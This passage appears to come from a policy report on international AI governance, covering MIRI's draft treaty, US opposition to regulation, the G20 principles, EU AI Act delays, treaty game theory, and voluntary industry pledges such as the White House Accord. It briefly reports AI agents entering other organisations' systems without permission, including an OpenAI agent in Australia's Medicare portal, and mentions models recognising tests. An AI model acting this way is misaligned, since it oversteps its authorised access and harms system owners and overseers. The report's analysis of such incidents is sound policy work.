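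Another objection is that the draft gives too much power to two governments. The United States and China would control inspections, the budget and the choice of Director-General, who heads the technical body. They could also amend the agreement by themselves, and their amendments would apply to everyone else. Developing countries have asked for a say in how the world governs AI, but this draft would give most of them no vote. The authors argue that the two countries already dominate AI and that a small council can react quickly. They add that the council could admit more members, although each would bring another veto.

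Critics could also object that the agreement would give governments more power over their own citizens, since it requires them to track researchers and restrict what they study. Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse this power. They consider the alternative worse, because a company that built a superintelligence it could control might leave between one and ten people in charge of the most powerful technology in history. That comparison is persuasive only if superintelligence is likely to arrive without an agreement. If it is far off, the agreement would certainly bring surveillance, while the danger of a company gaining that much power would be distant.

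The agreement's treatment of countries that don't join is the hardest part to defend. A treaty cannot normally take away the rights of a state that has not joined, yet under this one such a state could lose access to chips and face an attack on its data centres. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. Many international lawyers would reject that argument, because the article permits self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model is not an armed attack.

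Scher and colleagues answer that a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, so no country can claim a private right to build one. They would offer outsiders security and access to AI infrastructure before using pressure, and they cite the American and Israeli strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025 as a precedent for force. They acknowledge that a precedent shows only that governments can take such a step, not that it will work. Iran also had no nuclear weapons. The United States and China have them, and few governments would believe a threat to bomb data centres in either country, where a violation would matter most.

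The authors do not expect governments to adopt the whole draft at once. They propose stages that begin with transparency and trust-building measures, such as hotlines between American and Chinese officials and shared knowledge of where the world's AI chips are. Governments could take those steps without first agreeing on how dangerous superintelligence is, and the information would also help them check compliance with a much milder rule.

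## What one government's refusal does to everyone else's rules

MIRI's draft agreement would begin with the United States and China, but Trump has said he opposes any international regulation of AI. His refusal can affect other governments' rules in five ways. A treaty the United States hasn't joined would not bind American developers at home. Other states may fear losing investment if they regulate without the United States. Negotiators may weaken a treaty to keep the United States in it. American officials urge other countries not to regulate. Governments that never wanted rules also gain an excuse not to adopt them.

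The first effect follows from the law of treaties. The other four depend on why governments act as they do, which is much harder to establish.

### Developers at home and investment abroad

If every country except the United States ratified a treaty on frontier AI, OpenAI could still train its next model in Texas without being bound by it. Australia could be a party to the treaty and still have no right to be told promptly about an incident like the one at Medicare.

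British politics offers some evidence that governments fear losing American companies. In February 2025 the United Kingdom joined the United States in declining to sign the Paris AI summit's statement. *US and UK decline AI declaration over regulatory concerns*, an anonymous article that credits The Guardian, quotes a Labour MP who said Britain had "little strategic room but to be downstream of the US". The MP added that American companies might stop working with Britain's AI safety institute if the country seemed too restrictive. They could legally do so, because the institute tests models by agreement. But the MP is only one politician, and the government gave a different reason for not signing. According to HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*, a government spokesperson complained that the statement said little about global governance.

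The fear that regulation will drive investment away is more reasonable for some rules than for others. A company that moves a data centre out of France must still obey the AI Act when it sells its model there, so it gains little by leaving. But it can avoid a rule on training or internal use by doing that work in another country. Electricity, chips and land also affect where companies build, so it would be hard to show that an AI law had driven a particular investment away.

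### Texts weakened to keep Washington in

The Council of Europe's convention is the best example of a treaty that negotiators softened partly to accommodate the United States, which took part in the drafting as an observer. Euractiv reported in January 2024 that Washington, with support from several other countries, wanted the treaty to leave out private companies unless a party chose to include them. Article 3 of the final text is a compromise that lets each party decide how to deal with companies.

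That was under Biden, whose administration was much friendlier to AI rules than Trump's. The United States signed the convention but never ratified it. The negotiators accepted a weaker text and got only a signature in return, and its loose wording now applies to every country that ratifies. They can't strengthen it easily, because other governments also wanted the flexibility.

The declaration from the New Delhi AI summit in February 2026 is weaker evidence. According to MeriTalk, it stressed "industry-led voluntary measures", in line with the Trump administration's positions, whereas the declaration from the first summit, in Britain in 2023, had concentrated on safety. Michael Kratsios of the White House, who led the American delegation, recalled in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) how Vice President JD Vance had sought a year earlier to move the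 discussion "from safety to opportunity". But India, the host, had its own reasons to emphasise wider use of AI, so the resemblance doesn't prove that Washington caused the change.

### The Declaration on AI Opportunity

Since 2025 the United States has refused rules on AI and asked other governments to refuse them too. It has done the latter mainly through Pax Silica, a coalition that the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure the supply of chips, minerals and energy for AI. At the coalition's second summit, in Washington on 25 June 2026, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg presented a Declaration on AI Opportunity. He said governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", according to Prokerala's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau told the same summit that countries should "dispel the myth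 of AI global governance" developing at the UN or in China's proposed AI organisation.

The declaration is much milder than the speeches. The text, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs as *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, is little more than a page long. Its signatories support "a pro-growth regulatory environment", joint research, and private investment in data centres. It does not mention the UN, call for the repeal of any law, or include a commitment to test models. A government that signed it could still introduce mandatory audits if it considered them good for innovation.

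Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* notes that thirty-five countries and economies signed. That is more than the coalition's members, which were 24 countries, the EU and Taiwan. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) reports that the EU signed a separate Pax Silica declaration on supply chains the same day. The EU's signature on a text about chips is little evidence of whether it agrees with Landau on global governance.

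Some countries also had practical reasons to join. Helberg's projects include a $50 million aid package for an AI logistics platform in Panama and an industrial zone in the Philippines, according to Sentinel Assam's *US-Led PaxSilica Alliance Expands to 24 Countries, Strengthens Global AI Cooperation*. Bean supports the initiative but reports criticism that it is unfocused and centred on the United States, and finds few tangible outcomes so far.

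On the day of the summit, the US government's directive still kept foreign customers from using Anthropic's newest models, which was awkward for the American message. A partner country that feared dependence on American AI could have seen the directive as a reason to doubt "innovation sovereignty", Helberg's name for his alternative to building everything at home.

The coalition has since moved closer to discussing the content of national rules. On 15 November 2026, ten countries, including India, Japan and the United Kingdom, signed the San Francisco Declaration. They resolved to set up working groups, and one of the five proposed would cover "pro-innovation policy frameworks", according to Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). If officials in that group compared draft laws, the group could influence those laws more than a general statement could.

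### The appeal to the G20

In 2026 the United States chairs the G20, a forum of large economies. Before a ministerial meeting in North Carolina, a White House official said the United States would press members not to create new bodies to oversee AI (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*). Canada signalled it would argue for a balance between innovation and public safety.

Technology executives joined the meeting on 1 and 2 September. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, advised governments to "regulate practical and actual harm" rather than hypothetical harm, according to Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*. Elon Musk criticised European regulation. But according to TechRadar's *US and AI bosses ask G20 not to regulate AI*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind urged governments to establish safety testing. InfoCom's *Συναίνεση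 του G20 σε αμερικανικό πλαίσιο για πιο ευέλικτους κανόνες ΤΝ* (2026) reports that Hassabis and OpenAI's Sam Altman raised the need for international standards and oversight. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, supported innovation but warned of attacks by uncontrolled models and wanted close international coordination.

All G20 members, including China and Russia, endorsed the Carolina Principles, a set of non-binding guidelines. Business Standard and InfoCom report that the guidelines tell countries to avoid creating new regulators for AI, but the published text, the G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), has no such clause. Under the text, governments should apply existing rules for each sector "where appropriate", focus new regulation on "novel considerations that existing legal frameworks cannot adequately address", and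 consider what they lose by delaying a technology.

Virkkunen could accept all of those sentences and still defend the AI Act, because a model that escapes its developer's control is about as novel a consideration as regulators have faced. Washington got unanimous support for light regulation, but in terms that leave members free to regulate as strictly as they like. The final wording suggests that a text calling for light regulation can be weakened, just as one calling for strict rules can.

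Russia and China's support for the principles is not good evidence that the United States persuaded them. The principles call on members to "preserve national sovereignty" over emerging technologies, which both governments want anyway. Three weeks later, China's ambassador asked the Security Council for legal rules on large technology companies.

The G20 leaders were expected to adopt the principles in December. Their Florida summit was scheduled for 14 and 15 December (Волков, 2026, *Саммит G20 во Флориде 14-15 декабря 2026. Обновляется*), so no leaders' text existed at the start of the month. NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda* lists AI and emerging technologies as one of three main subjects, along with deregulation and energy. The G20 cannot create legal duties, but Stan expects regulators to cite whatever it agrees, so the exact wording matters somewhat.

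### Did American pressure delay Europe's rules?

The United States has put far more pressure on the EU than on other partners, and has tied some of it to tariffs. On 24 November 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick offered Brussels a "cool steel and aluminum deal" if it rolled back its technology rules (Bloomberg, *Lutnick Says EU Must Ease Tech Rules for Lower Steel Tariffs*, 2025). The US tariff on both metals was 50 per cent. Teresa Ribera, a vice-president of the European Commission, replied that the rules were "not up for negotiation" (Bloomberg, *EU Rejects US Demand to Ease Tech Rules for Lower Steel Tariffs*, 2025).

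The pressure continued through 2026. In April the EU agreed to a "digital dialogue" with Washington but refused to reopen its main laws, and the metal tariffs stayed in place (Euronews, 2026). In July American lawmakers urged Trump to open a trade investigation that could have led to further tariffs (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*). A post by Penfrat (2026) quotes an October Politico report that Washington had renewed its warning about steel.

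These demands mostly concerned two other laws, the Digital Markets Act, which aims to stop the largest online platforms from shutting out competitors, and the Digital Services Act, which covers how platforms handle illegal content and other risks. The AI Act was attacked more in speeches than in tariff offers. Vance had warned in Paris that "excessive regulation" could cripple the industry (Fortune, 2025).

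The EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk uses. *Thrown under the omnibus*, from the think tank ECFR, treats the package that contained the delay as part of a pattern in which Brussels tries to appease Washington and gets further demands in return. The timing gives this some support, since Vance and American companies had criticised the Act well before the Commission proposed the delay on 19 November 2025. But Lutnick's steel offer can't have caused the proposal, because it came five days later.

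Europeans also had reasons of their own. In 2024 Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, warned in a report for the Commission that the EU was losing competitiveness. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, among them Airbus, ASML and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act. The leaders of Germany and France supported a delay for high-risk systems that November. The bodies writing the Act's technical standards were late, so a company could have faced duties in August 2026 without knowing exactly how to meet them. DIGIT reports that the Commission called the package simplification and denied that it was deregulation.

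European industry and governments probably account for most of the EU's delay, although American pressure may have made it easier to agree. The choice of which rules to delay is better evidence of the cause than the timing is. The EU postponed duties that matter greatly to European banks, manufacturers and hospitals. It kept the timetable for the rules on general-purpose models, which apply most directly to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It also kept the Digital Markets Act in force, even though Lutnick had offered something in return for loosening it. If American pressure had been the main cause, the EU would more likely have given way on those laws first.

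The EU could still give way less visibly, by enforcing a law gently. The US government's message in October was about softer enforcement, which needs no vote in the European Parliament and leaves little trace. If the Commission never fined an American AI developer, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the developers were complying well or the Commission was being cautious about tariffs.

### A convenient excuse

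Governments sometimes use another country's refusal as an excuse, though they rarely admit it. Canada's withdrawal from the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty that set emission targets for rich countries, is a clear example. When Canada announced the withdrawal in December 2011, its environment minister argued that the treaty could not work without the United States and China. The objection was serious, but Canada was also far above its own target and would have had to buy expensive emission credits to comply.

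It is similarly hard to tell why the British government has still not introduced the binding AI rules it promised in 2024. Ministers might sincerely fear that American companies would stop cooperating, or they might have lost interest and find the American position useful. If the US adopted a law such as the FRONTIER Act and Britain still did nothing, the second explanation would look much more likely.

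### Where a refusal has no effect

American companies still have to obey foreign law when they sell abroad, so EU rules can spread without a treaty. A company that wants European customers has to meet European standards, and it will often apply them everywhere if making two versions of the product costs more. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect and explains it in her 2020 book of that title.

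Some rules for frontier AI are hard to confine to one region. If OpenAI tests a model for dangerous cyber skills because the AI Act requires it, the results apply to the same model in Ohio. The company could hardly protect the European copy of the model's weights from theft while leaving the American copy unprotected. Other duties, such as labeling generated images or including certain terms in contracts with European customers, are easier to limit to one region.

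A company can also stay out of the market. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release in the EU a model that could process images, citing regulatory uncertainty. The effect is weakest on research and testing done before a product is sold, most of which the AI Act excludes. CEPA's *Is the Brussels Effect Fading* argues that the EU is moving closer to the American approach. If that continued, the EU would have fewer strict rules to spread to other countries.

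State law also binds American developers at home, whatever Trump tells foreign leaders. California cannot join a treaty, but its legislators could, for example, adopt the EU code's broader definition of an incident without approval from the president or the Senate. A developer would then have to report stolen model weights to both California and the EU.

### Why some countries join and others don't

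In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett studies when countries will join a treaty that nobody can force on them. He calls an agreement self-enforcing if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

An example in the spirit of Barrett's models shows why such agreements often stay small. Suppose there are ten identical countries. A country that restrains its developers loses 3.5 units and gives every country, including itself, 1 unit of benefit. Each country gains 10 − 3.5 = 6.5 units if all ten do this, but a country that does it alone loses 2.5.

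A treaty becomes worthwhile for its members once four countries have joined, because each then gets 4 − 3.5 = 0.5. None of the four gains by leaving. If one left, the other three would each get 3 − 3.5 = −0.5 by carrying on, so they would give up and the one that left would get nothing. But a fifth country gets 4 by staying outside and only 5 − 3.5 = 1.5 by joining, so it leaves the work to the others, which economists call free riding. The treaty stops at four members, and the ten countries together get 26 instead of the 65 they would get if all of them joined.

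Trade measures can change this. Suppose every member stops trading with outsiders, and each ban reduces an outsider's net benefit by 0.5. With four members, an outsider still does better by staying out, getting 4 − 2 = 2 rather than the 1.5 it would get by joining. With six members, it gets 6 − 3 = 3 by staying out and 7 − 3.5 = 3.5 by joining. It therefore joins, which increases the pressure on the remaining outsiders until all ten states are members. A minimum participation clause can delay the treaty's entry into force until enough states, six in this example, have joined. The example ignores the harm the bans do to the members themselves.

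That last simplification matters a great deal for frontier AI, because the United States is not one of ten equal countries. It supplies most of the leading models and designs most of the leading chips. If other countries stopped buying them, they would probably hurt themselves more than they hurt the United States.

### Three treaties as precedents

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is the success that Barrett's theory explains best. It could take effect only after at least 11 states with two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals had joined. Members had to ban trade in the chemicals with non-members, and a later fund paid developing countries' extra costs. Every UN member state eventually ratified it.

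The treaty also had strong American support. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), Barrett cites US government estimates that the cuts would cost the country about $21 billion and bring benefits of over a trillion dollars, even if it acted alone. DuPont, the largest American producer, came to support international limits and could sell substitutes. Frontier AI has no such substitute, and no comparable estimate has persuaded the US government that restraint is in its interest. Advanced chips most resemble the ozone chemicals, because only a few companies make them and customs officers can count them. But a trade ban needs the support of the countries that control the supply, and the most important of these for AI is the United States, which refuses to regulate its AI companies.

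The US rejection of the Kyoto Protocol weakened the treaty's rules because every remaining large emitter could ask for more in return for joining. To enter into force, the 1997 treaty needed ratification by 55 countries, including rich countries responsible for 55 per cent of that group's emissions in 1990. The United States had produced 36 per cent. When President George W. Bush rejected the treaty in 2001, only 64 per cent remained, so Russia, with 17 per cent, could block it by itself. The remaining negotiators granted Russia, Japan and Canada generous credits for forests that absorb carbon, and the treaty entered into force in 2005.

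A rule on frontier AI should cost less than Kyoto's targets, because it would apply to a handful of companies rather than to power stations, factories and cars across whole economies. But it would depend more on every developer being covered. Each tonne of carbon that Kyoto prevented helped a little, whoever else was polluting, whereas a single AI developer outside a treaty could cause the accident the treaty was meant to prevent. Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* (2007) describes such problems as depending on the weakest link, as smallpox eradication did.

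Campaigners and mid-sized countries produced the landmine convention of 1997 without the United States, China or Russia. Ratification by any 40 countries was enough to bring it into force, which happened in 1999. Around 160 states now belong, and members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. The treaty also made the weapon disreputable, and for many years the United States exported none and used almost none.

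That stigma held best among countries that had little need for mines. The United States supplied them to Ukraine in 2024, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states later left the treaty because they feared Russia. Governments regard frontier AI as far more valuable than landmines, so they would give it up less readily. A dangerous training run is also harder to stigmatise because, unlike a landmine, it has no victims who can speak at a conference and is not something anyone can recognise. A norm might work better against a narrower practice that few governments want to defend, such as letting an AI system launch nuclear weapons.

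### Everyone except one

A treaty that capped training would probably leave out far more computing power if only the United States refused to join than if only China did. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), a widely used breakdown of where computing power is located, found that in March 2025 about 75 per cent of the capacity in its data was in the United States and 15 per cent was in China. These shares are a rough guide, because the data covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's total and companies have built a great deal since.

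The table also gives an estimate of how many training runs of 10^26 operations the missing country could carry out at once. The estimate is based on a world stock of four million H100 chips, which is low for late 2026, and 29,000 chips for each 100-day run.

| | Everyone except the US | Everyone except China |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power inside the treaty | About 25% | About 85% |
| Chips in the missing country | 3 million | 600,000 |
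| Frontier training runs possible there at once | About 100 | About 20 |

The first treaty would not cover most of the activity it was meant to limit. It would cover Chinese and European developers, and data centres that American companies run abroad. Its members would also include Taiwan and the Netherlands, where ASML builds the machines that print the most advanced chips. In theory, these two could cut off American laboratories' supply of new chips, but Taiwan is very unlikely to try because it depends on the United States for its defence.

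The second treaty would cover a far larger share of computing power, 85 per cent. It would apply to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at home, and its members could deny chips to China. It would also reach much of the computing power that Chinese companies rent remotely. But China would still have enough chips for about 20 frontier runs at once, so the 85 per cent figure overstates the protection the treaty would give. American developers would be bound while Chinese ones were not, which Trump says he will not accept. The threat to withhold chips is also less effective against China because its government already discourages imports of Nvidia's H200.

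A duty to report incidents depends much less on every country joining. If every country except China joined, the treaty would still cover most frontier developers, and a missing Chinese report would not make an American one less informative.

### Would American consent have been enough?

The years before Trump's return are a partial test of whether US refusal explains the lack of binding rules. Biden's government required frontier developers to share test results, supported work on AI at the UN and signed the Council of Europe's AI convention. Yet when he left office in January 2025, governments had not begun negotiating a treaty on frontier models. The convention is vague, and Britain, Norway and Switzerland have still not ratified it, although nothing in American policy prevents them.

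American consent alone would not have produced a binding cap on training. A treaty would have needed the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, and China would have had to accept limits it has never publicly offered. The parties would also have needed ways to find hidden data centres and keep a compute threshold up to date. A president who wanted such a treaty might have left office before negotiations ended.

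US consent would probably have been enough for a narrower agreement. The United States could have agreed with Australia, Britain, Japan and the EU that each government would make its developers report serious incidents promptly to the country affected. That agreement would have covered OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI without China's participation. It would have needed a domestic law to back it, but no inspection of secret sites. If the rule had set a deadline of 72 hours after discovery, OpenAI would have had to tell the Australian government about the Medicare intrusion in August.

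## Voluntary commitments by companies

Governments have not made even that narrow agreement, so Australia and other countries still depend largely on what developers choose to promise. A voluntary commitment is a company's public promise to do something that no law requires. A company that breaks one can still suffer for it. Customers may go elsewhere after bad publicity, and investors may sell their shares. Employees can object too, as OpenAI's did before its president backed out of a planned $25 million political donation. Consumer-protection law forbids false claims about a product, including claims the company had no duty to make. Legislators who lose patience can also pass a law stricter than the promise.

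Nearly all of these pressures depend on outsiders noticing a breach. Suppose that keeping a promise would delay a model and cost its developer $500 million, and that outsiders would have a one in four chance of discovering a breach. A company that cares only about money will keep the promise only if exposure would cost it more than $2 billion. Public pressure can more easily enforce a promise to publish something than a promise about what happens inside a laboratory, because anyone can see whether the document has appeared.

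### The White House Accord

The most prominent current example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. The companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) links the accord's wording on hacking to a series of disclosures by three of the signatories. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had reported incidents of their own.

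The two-page document describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and after release. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
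3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

Unlike the EU's binding AI Act, which mostly excludes research and testing before a product reaches the market, the Accord's first layer applies during training, which is when OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal. A company that followed the Accord well might have stopped that agent or noticed it sooner. But none of the four layers includes telling a system's owner that a model has broken into it, which was Australia's main complaint.

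Members of the administration's AI task force met the six companies on 3 December to set dates. The table is based on the White House statement as reported by CNA (2026).

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a process for putting technical controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for their controls |
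| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have the board committee meet to review compliance |

Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, quotes more of the statement in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), including its description of the process due in December as "a roadmap and timeline". The companies therefore have to produce a plan for their technical controls by the end of the year, but could take much longer to build them. The board meeting is only an aim, so a company whose committee first met in March would not clearly have broken its commitment.

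The dates make the pledge easier to check. A journalist can ask a company on 1 January whether it has hired an auditor and who the auditor is. It would be harder to prove that a company lacked the "robust internal controls" mentioned in the Accord.

### What the Accord leaves open

The companies set the standard themselves. They agreed to meet regularly to "establish standards and best practices", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the document names no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method. Six companies with different views of the danger may agree only on what the least cautious of them will accept. The December statement also refers to "internal" standards, which might mean that each company has its own.

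This affects how much an audit can reveal. Under the third layer, the auditor assesses whether a company's controls work as intended, but the company decides what the controls are meant to do. Suppose one developer reviews every action its agents take on the internet, while another reviews one in a thousand. Both could pass if they followed their plans, although the second would miss most break-ins. The timetable makes the problem worse at first, because the auditors are due a month before the minimum standards. At the panel in Washington two days before the meeting, Schruers, the head of the technology trade association, had asked which standard an auditor would use, and the December dates do not settle that question.

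The board committee receives the auditor's reports, but the Accord does not require a company to show them to the government, other countries or the public. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, welcomed the independent auditors but wants them to report to a federal agency rather than to company leaders, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?*. His change would matter a great deal if an auditor found a serious fault, because under the current terms a company might fix it without telling other developers whose systems have the same fault.

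The Accord also gives no one outside a company the power to stop a release. The board committee comes closest, since it must ensure that the company remedies any problems, and a determined committee could block a model's release until it does. But the Accord does not define "independent", and the committee's strength will depend on who controls the board. At Meta, Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes and could replace directors who opposed him.

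Several important companies are also outside the Accord. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, among those who attended the meeting but did not sign. Both companies develop their own models and rent computing power to other developers. It isn't known whether anybody asked them to sign. No Chinese or European developer signed either, so the Accord does not address incidents that a foreign laboratory might cause in the United States.

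### The case for self-policing

Trump argues that companies already have good reasons to be careful. "They understand that they have to self-police," he told reporters (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). He called the Accord "morally binding" and said the United States would never stifle the technology. Vice President JD Vance also said he preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, added that existing security laws would punish companies that neglected problems.

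Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, made a less political case for the approach to Rugaber and colleagues, saying it left companies room to innovate, including in making their models safer. A statute that prescribed a particular test could be out of date within a year, whereas engineers who meet every few months can replace a test that models have learned to recognise.

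Speed is another argument for a pledge over an international agreement. The Accord's deadline for minimum standards falls about four months after its signing. The Council of Europe began studying a possible AI convention in 2019, and the result is still not in force. But the Accord was quick partly because it asked for little that was new. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of the measures in some form or had promised them before. A treaty that asked countries only to continue what they were doing could also move fairly fast.

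The Accord was a larger change for the administration. Eastland (2026) explains in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that officials had distrusted the groups best placed to evaluate frontier models. Many of those groups have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible through careful reasoning and whose supporters often favour slower AI development. Now that Trump has signed a document recommending outside evaluators, it is harder for his officials to reject the idea. Eastland also cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which more than seven in ten voters preferred candidates who backed stricter guardrails, so the November elections may explain part of the shift.

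Critics mostly doubt that the companies' incentives are as good as Trump believes. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told Rugaber and colleagues that frontier developers were in a race that led to unsafe decisions, while the American people bore the consequences. He wanted legal liability and regulation. Senator Elizabeth Warren called self-regulation "a recipe for disaster", according to Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026). In response to Sacks, safety advocates said that the laws he had in mind apply only after the damage has happened, The News International reports.

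Pascal's point about who bears the harm is the most convincing of these. A developer suffers if its model leaks the developer's own secrets, so it has a strong reason to prevent that. When OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal, most of the trouble fell on Australian officials, who neither own shares in OpenAI nor vote in American elections. The company's self-interest protects them less well. Sacks has a reply, since the prospect of punishment after an accident can make a company more careful beforehand. But that works only if someone can identify the company at fault and the company can pay for the damage. No company could pay for the worst accidents that Amodei and others describe.

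### What companies did with their 2023 commitments

The Accord is too recent to judge by its results, but the Biden administration collected similar promises. In July 2023 it announced eight voluntary commitments by seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to have insiders and outsiders test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, protect their model weights, and publish what their models could and could not do. The commitments were to last until regulations covering the same issues came into force. Trump cancelled Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody withdrew the commitments.

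Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, measured how well all 16 companies had kept their commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats, and looked for proof of each in documents the company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about three-quarters, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

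The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first, with 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple came last with four. Five of the six companies that signed the Accord in 2026 were in the study:

| Company | Indicators met, out of 30 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 25 | 83% |
| Anthropic | 24 | 80% |
| Google | 23 | 77% |
| Meta | 20 | 67% |
| Nvidia | 15 | 50% |
| xAI | Did not sign in 2023 | None |

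A missing point means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence that a company had kept its promise. It does not prove that the company broke it, since most of the commitments did not require companies to publish such evidence. This matters most for the protection of model weights, because companies have good reason not to describe their defences in detail. Eleven of the 16 companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero on this commitment. The paper gives the average score for it as 17 per cent in one place and 22.9 per cent in another. The lower figure fits the individual scores better. Three companies met two of the three indicators, and if the other two companies that scored above zero met one each, the total is 8 out of 48, or 17 per cent.

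Some high scores also mean little. The companies averaged 92 per cent on labelling AI-generated sound and images, but many got full marks because they made no models that produced either. Every company got the point for reporting what its models could do, which companies already do when they advertise. By contrast, only OpenAI and Anthropic met the indicator for sharing information with the government, through agreements that let a federal institute test their models.

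The study cannot show how much the promises changed what companies did. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69 per cent, and the eight that followed two months later averaged 45 per cent. Wang and colleagues suspect the commitments already fitted the first group's business better. If so, a company's score partly reflects what it would have done without promising anything, and nobody has a comparable group of companies that were never asked to sign to measure the difference.

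Wang and colleagues recommend that commitments be precise about the goal and about what counts as evidence, fit each company's role in the industry, and let the public check them, for example through a report after six months. The Accord fits companies' roles better than the 2023 text did, because it concerns only companies that train and deploy frontier models, but it is about as vague on what counts as good enough. Its deadlines should help, but the companies have not promised to publish anything about how well their controls work.

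Another voluntary scheme has been even harder to check. *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the administration was negotiating with companies over benchmarks and timelines for new models, and over who would get access to them in the United States and abroad. Officials finished a framework for voluntary government reviews by the 1 August deadline in Trump's June order. But Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that the White House would not say whether it planned to publish the framework. If the public can't read what a company has agreed to, the threat of bad publicity can't make the company comply.

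### The Seoul commitments and Anthropic's pledge to pause

In May 2024, at the AI summit in Seoul, sixteen developers from several countries signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, the most demanding joint promise companies have made. Four more joined later. Each company agreed to publish a framework stating what level of risk it would consider intolerable, and to do so by the next summit, in February 2025. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below that level.

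In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, an American organisation that tests frontier models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks. All twelve were among the twenty signatories, so three-fifths had done what they promised, some of them late. That is a mediocre record for a promise that mainly involved writing a document, but almost no company had published anything like this two years earlier. The frameworks also gave outsiders specific statements to cite when challenging the companies.

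Promises to publish safety frameworks proved easier to keep than promises to stop development. Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and pledged in it to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. A rewritten policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge and relies instead on published safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

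Anthropic's change fits the prisoner's dilemma, because a company that pauses alone falls behind. If Anthropic's rivals were less careful, a pause might have made things worse by leaving them in front. But this was equally true in 2023, when Anthropic made the pledge. The main change since then was that it had more powerful models and far more revenue, so the pledge had become more likely to hurt its business.

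The new policy is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul text, which contains no exception for companies with close competitors. Anthropic could reply that each signatory chose its own thresholds and may revise them. If so, the Seoul promise not to build an intolerably risky model never constrained a company much, because the company could change its mind about what was intolerable, and no customer, government or fellow signatory had a right to object.

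### The pauses of 2026

Later that year, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work without any legal order, which complicates this picture. The first pauses followed the attack on Hugging Face in July. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026). In reinforcement learning, a model improves by trial and error and receives a reward for success. Anthropic disclosed in a post on 31 August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

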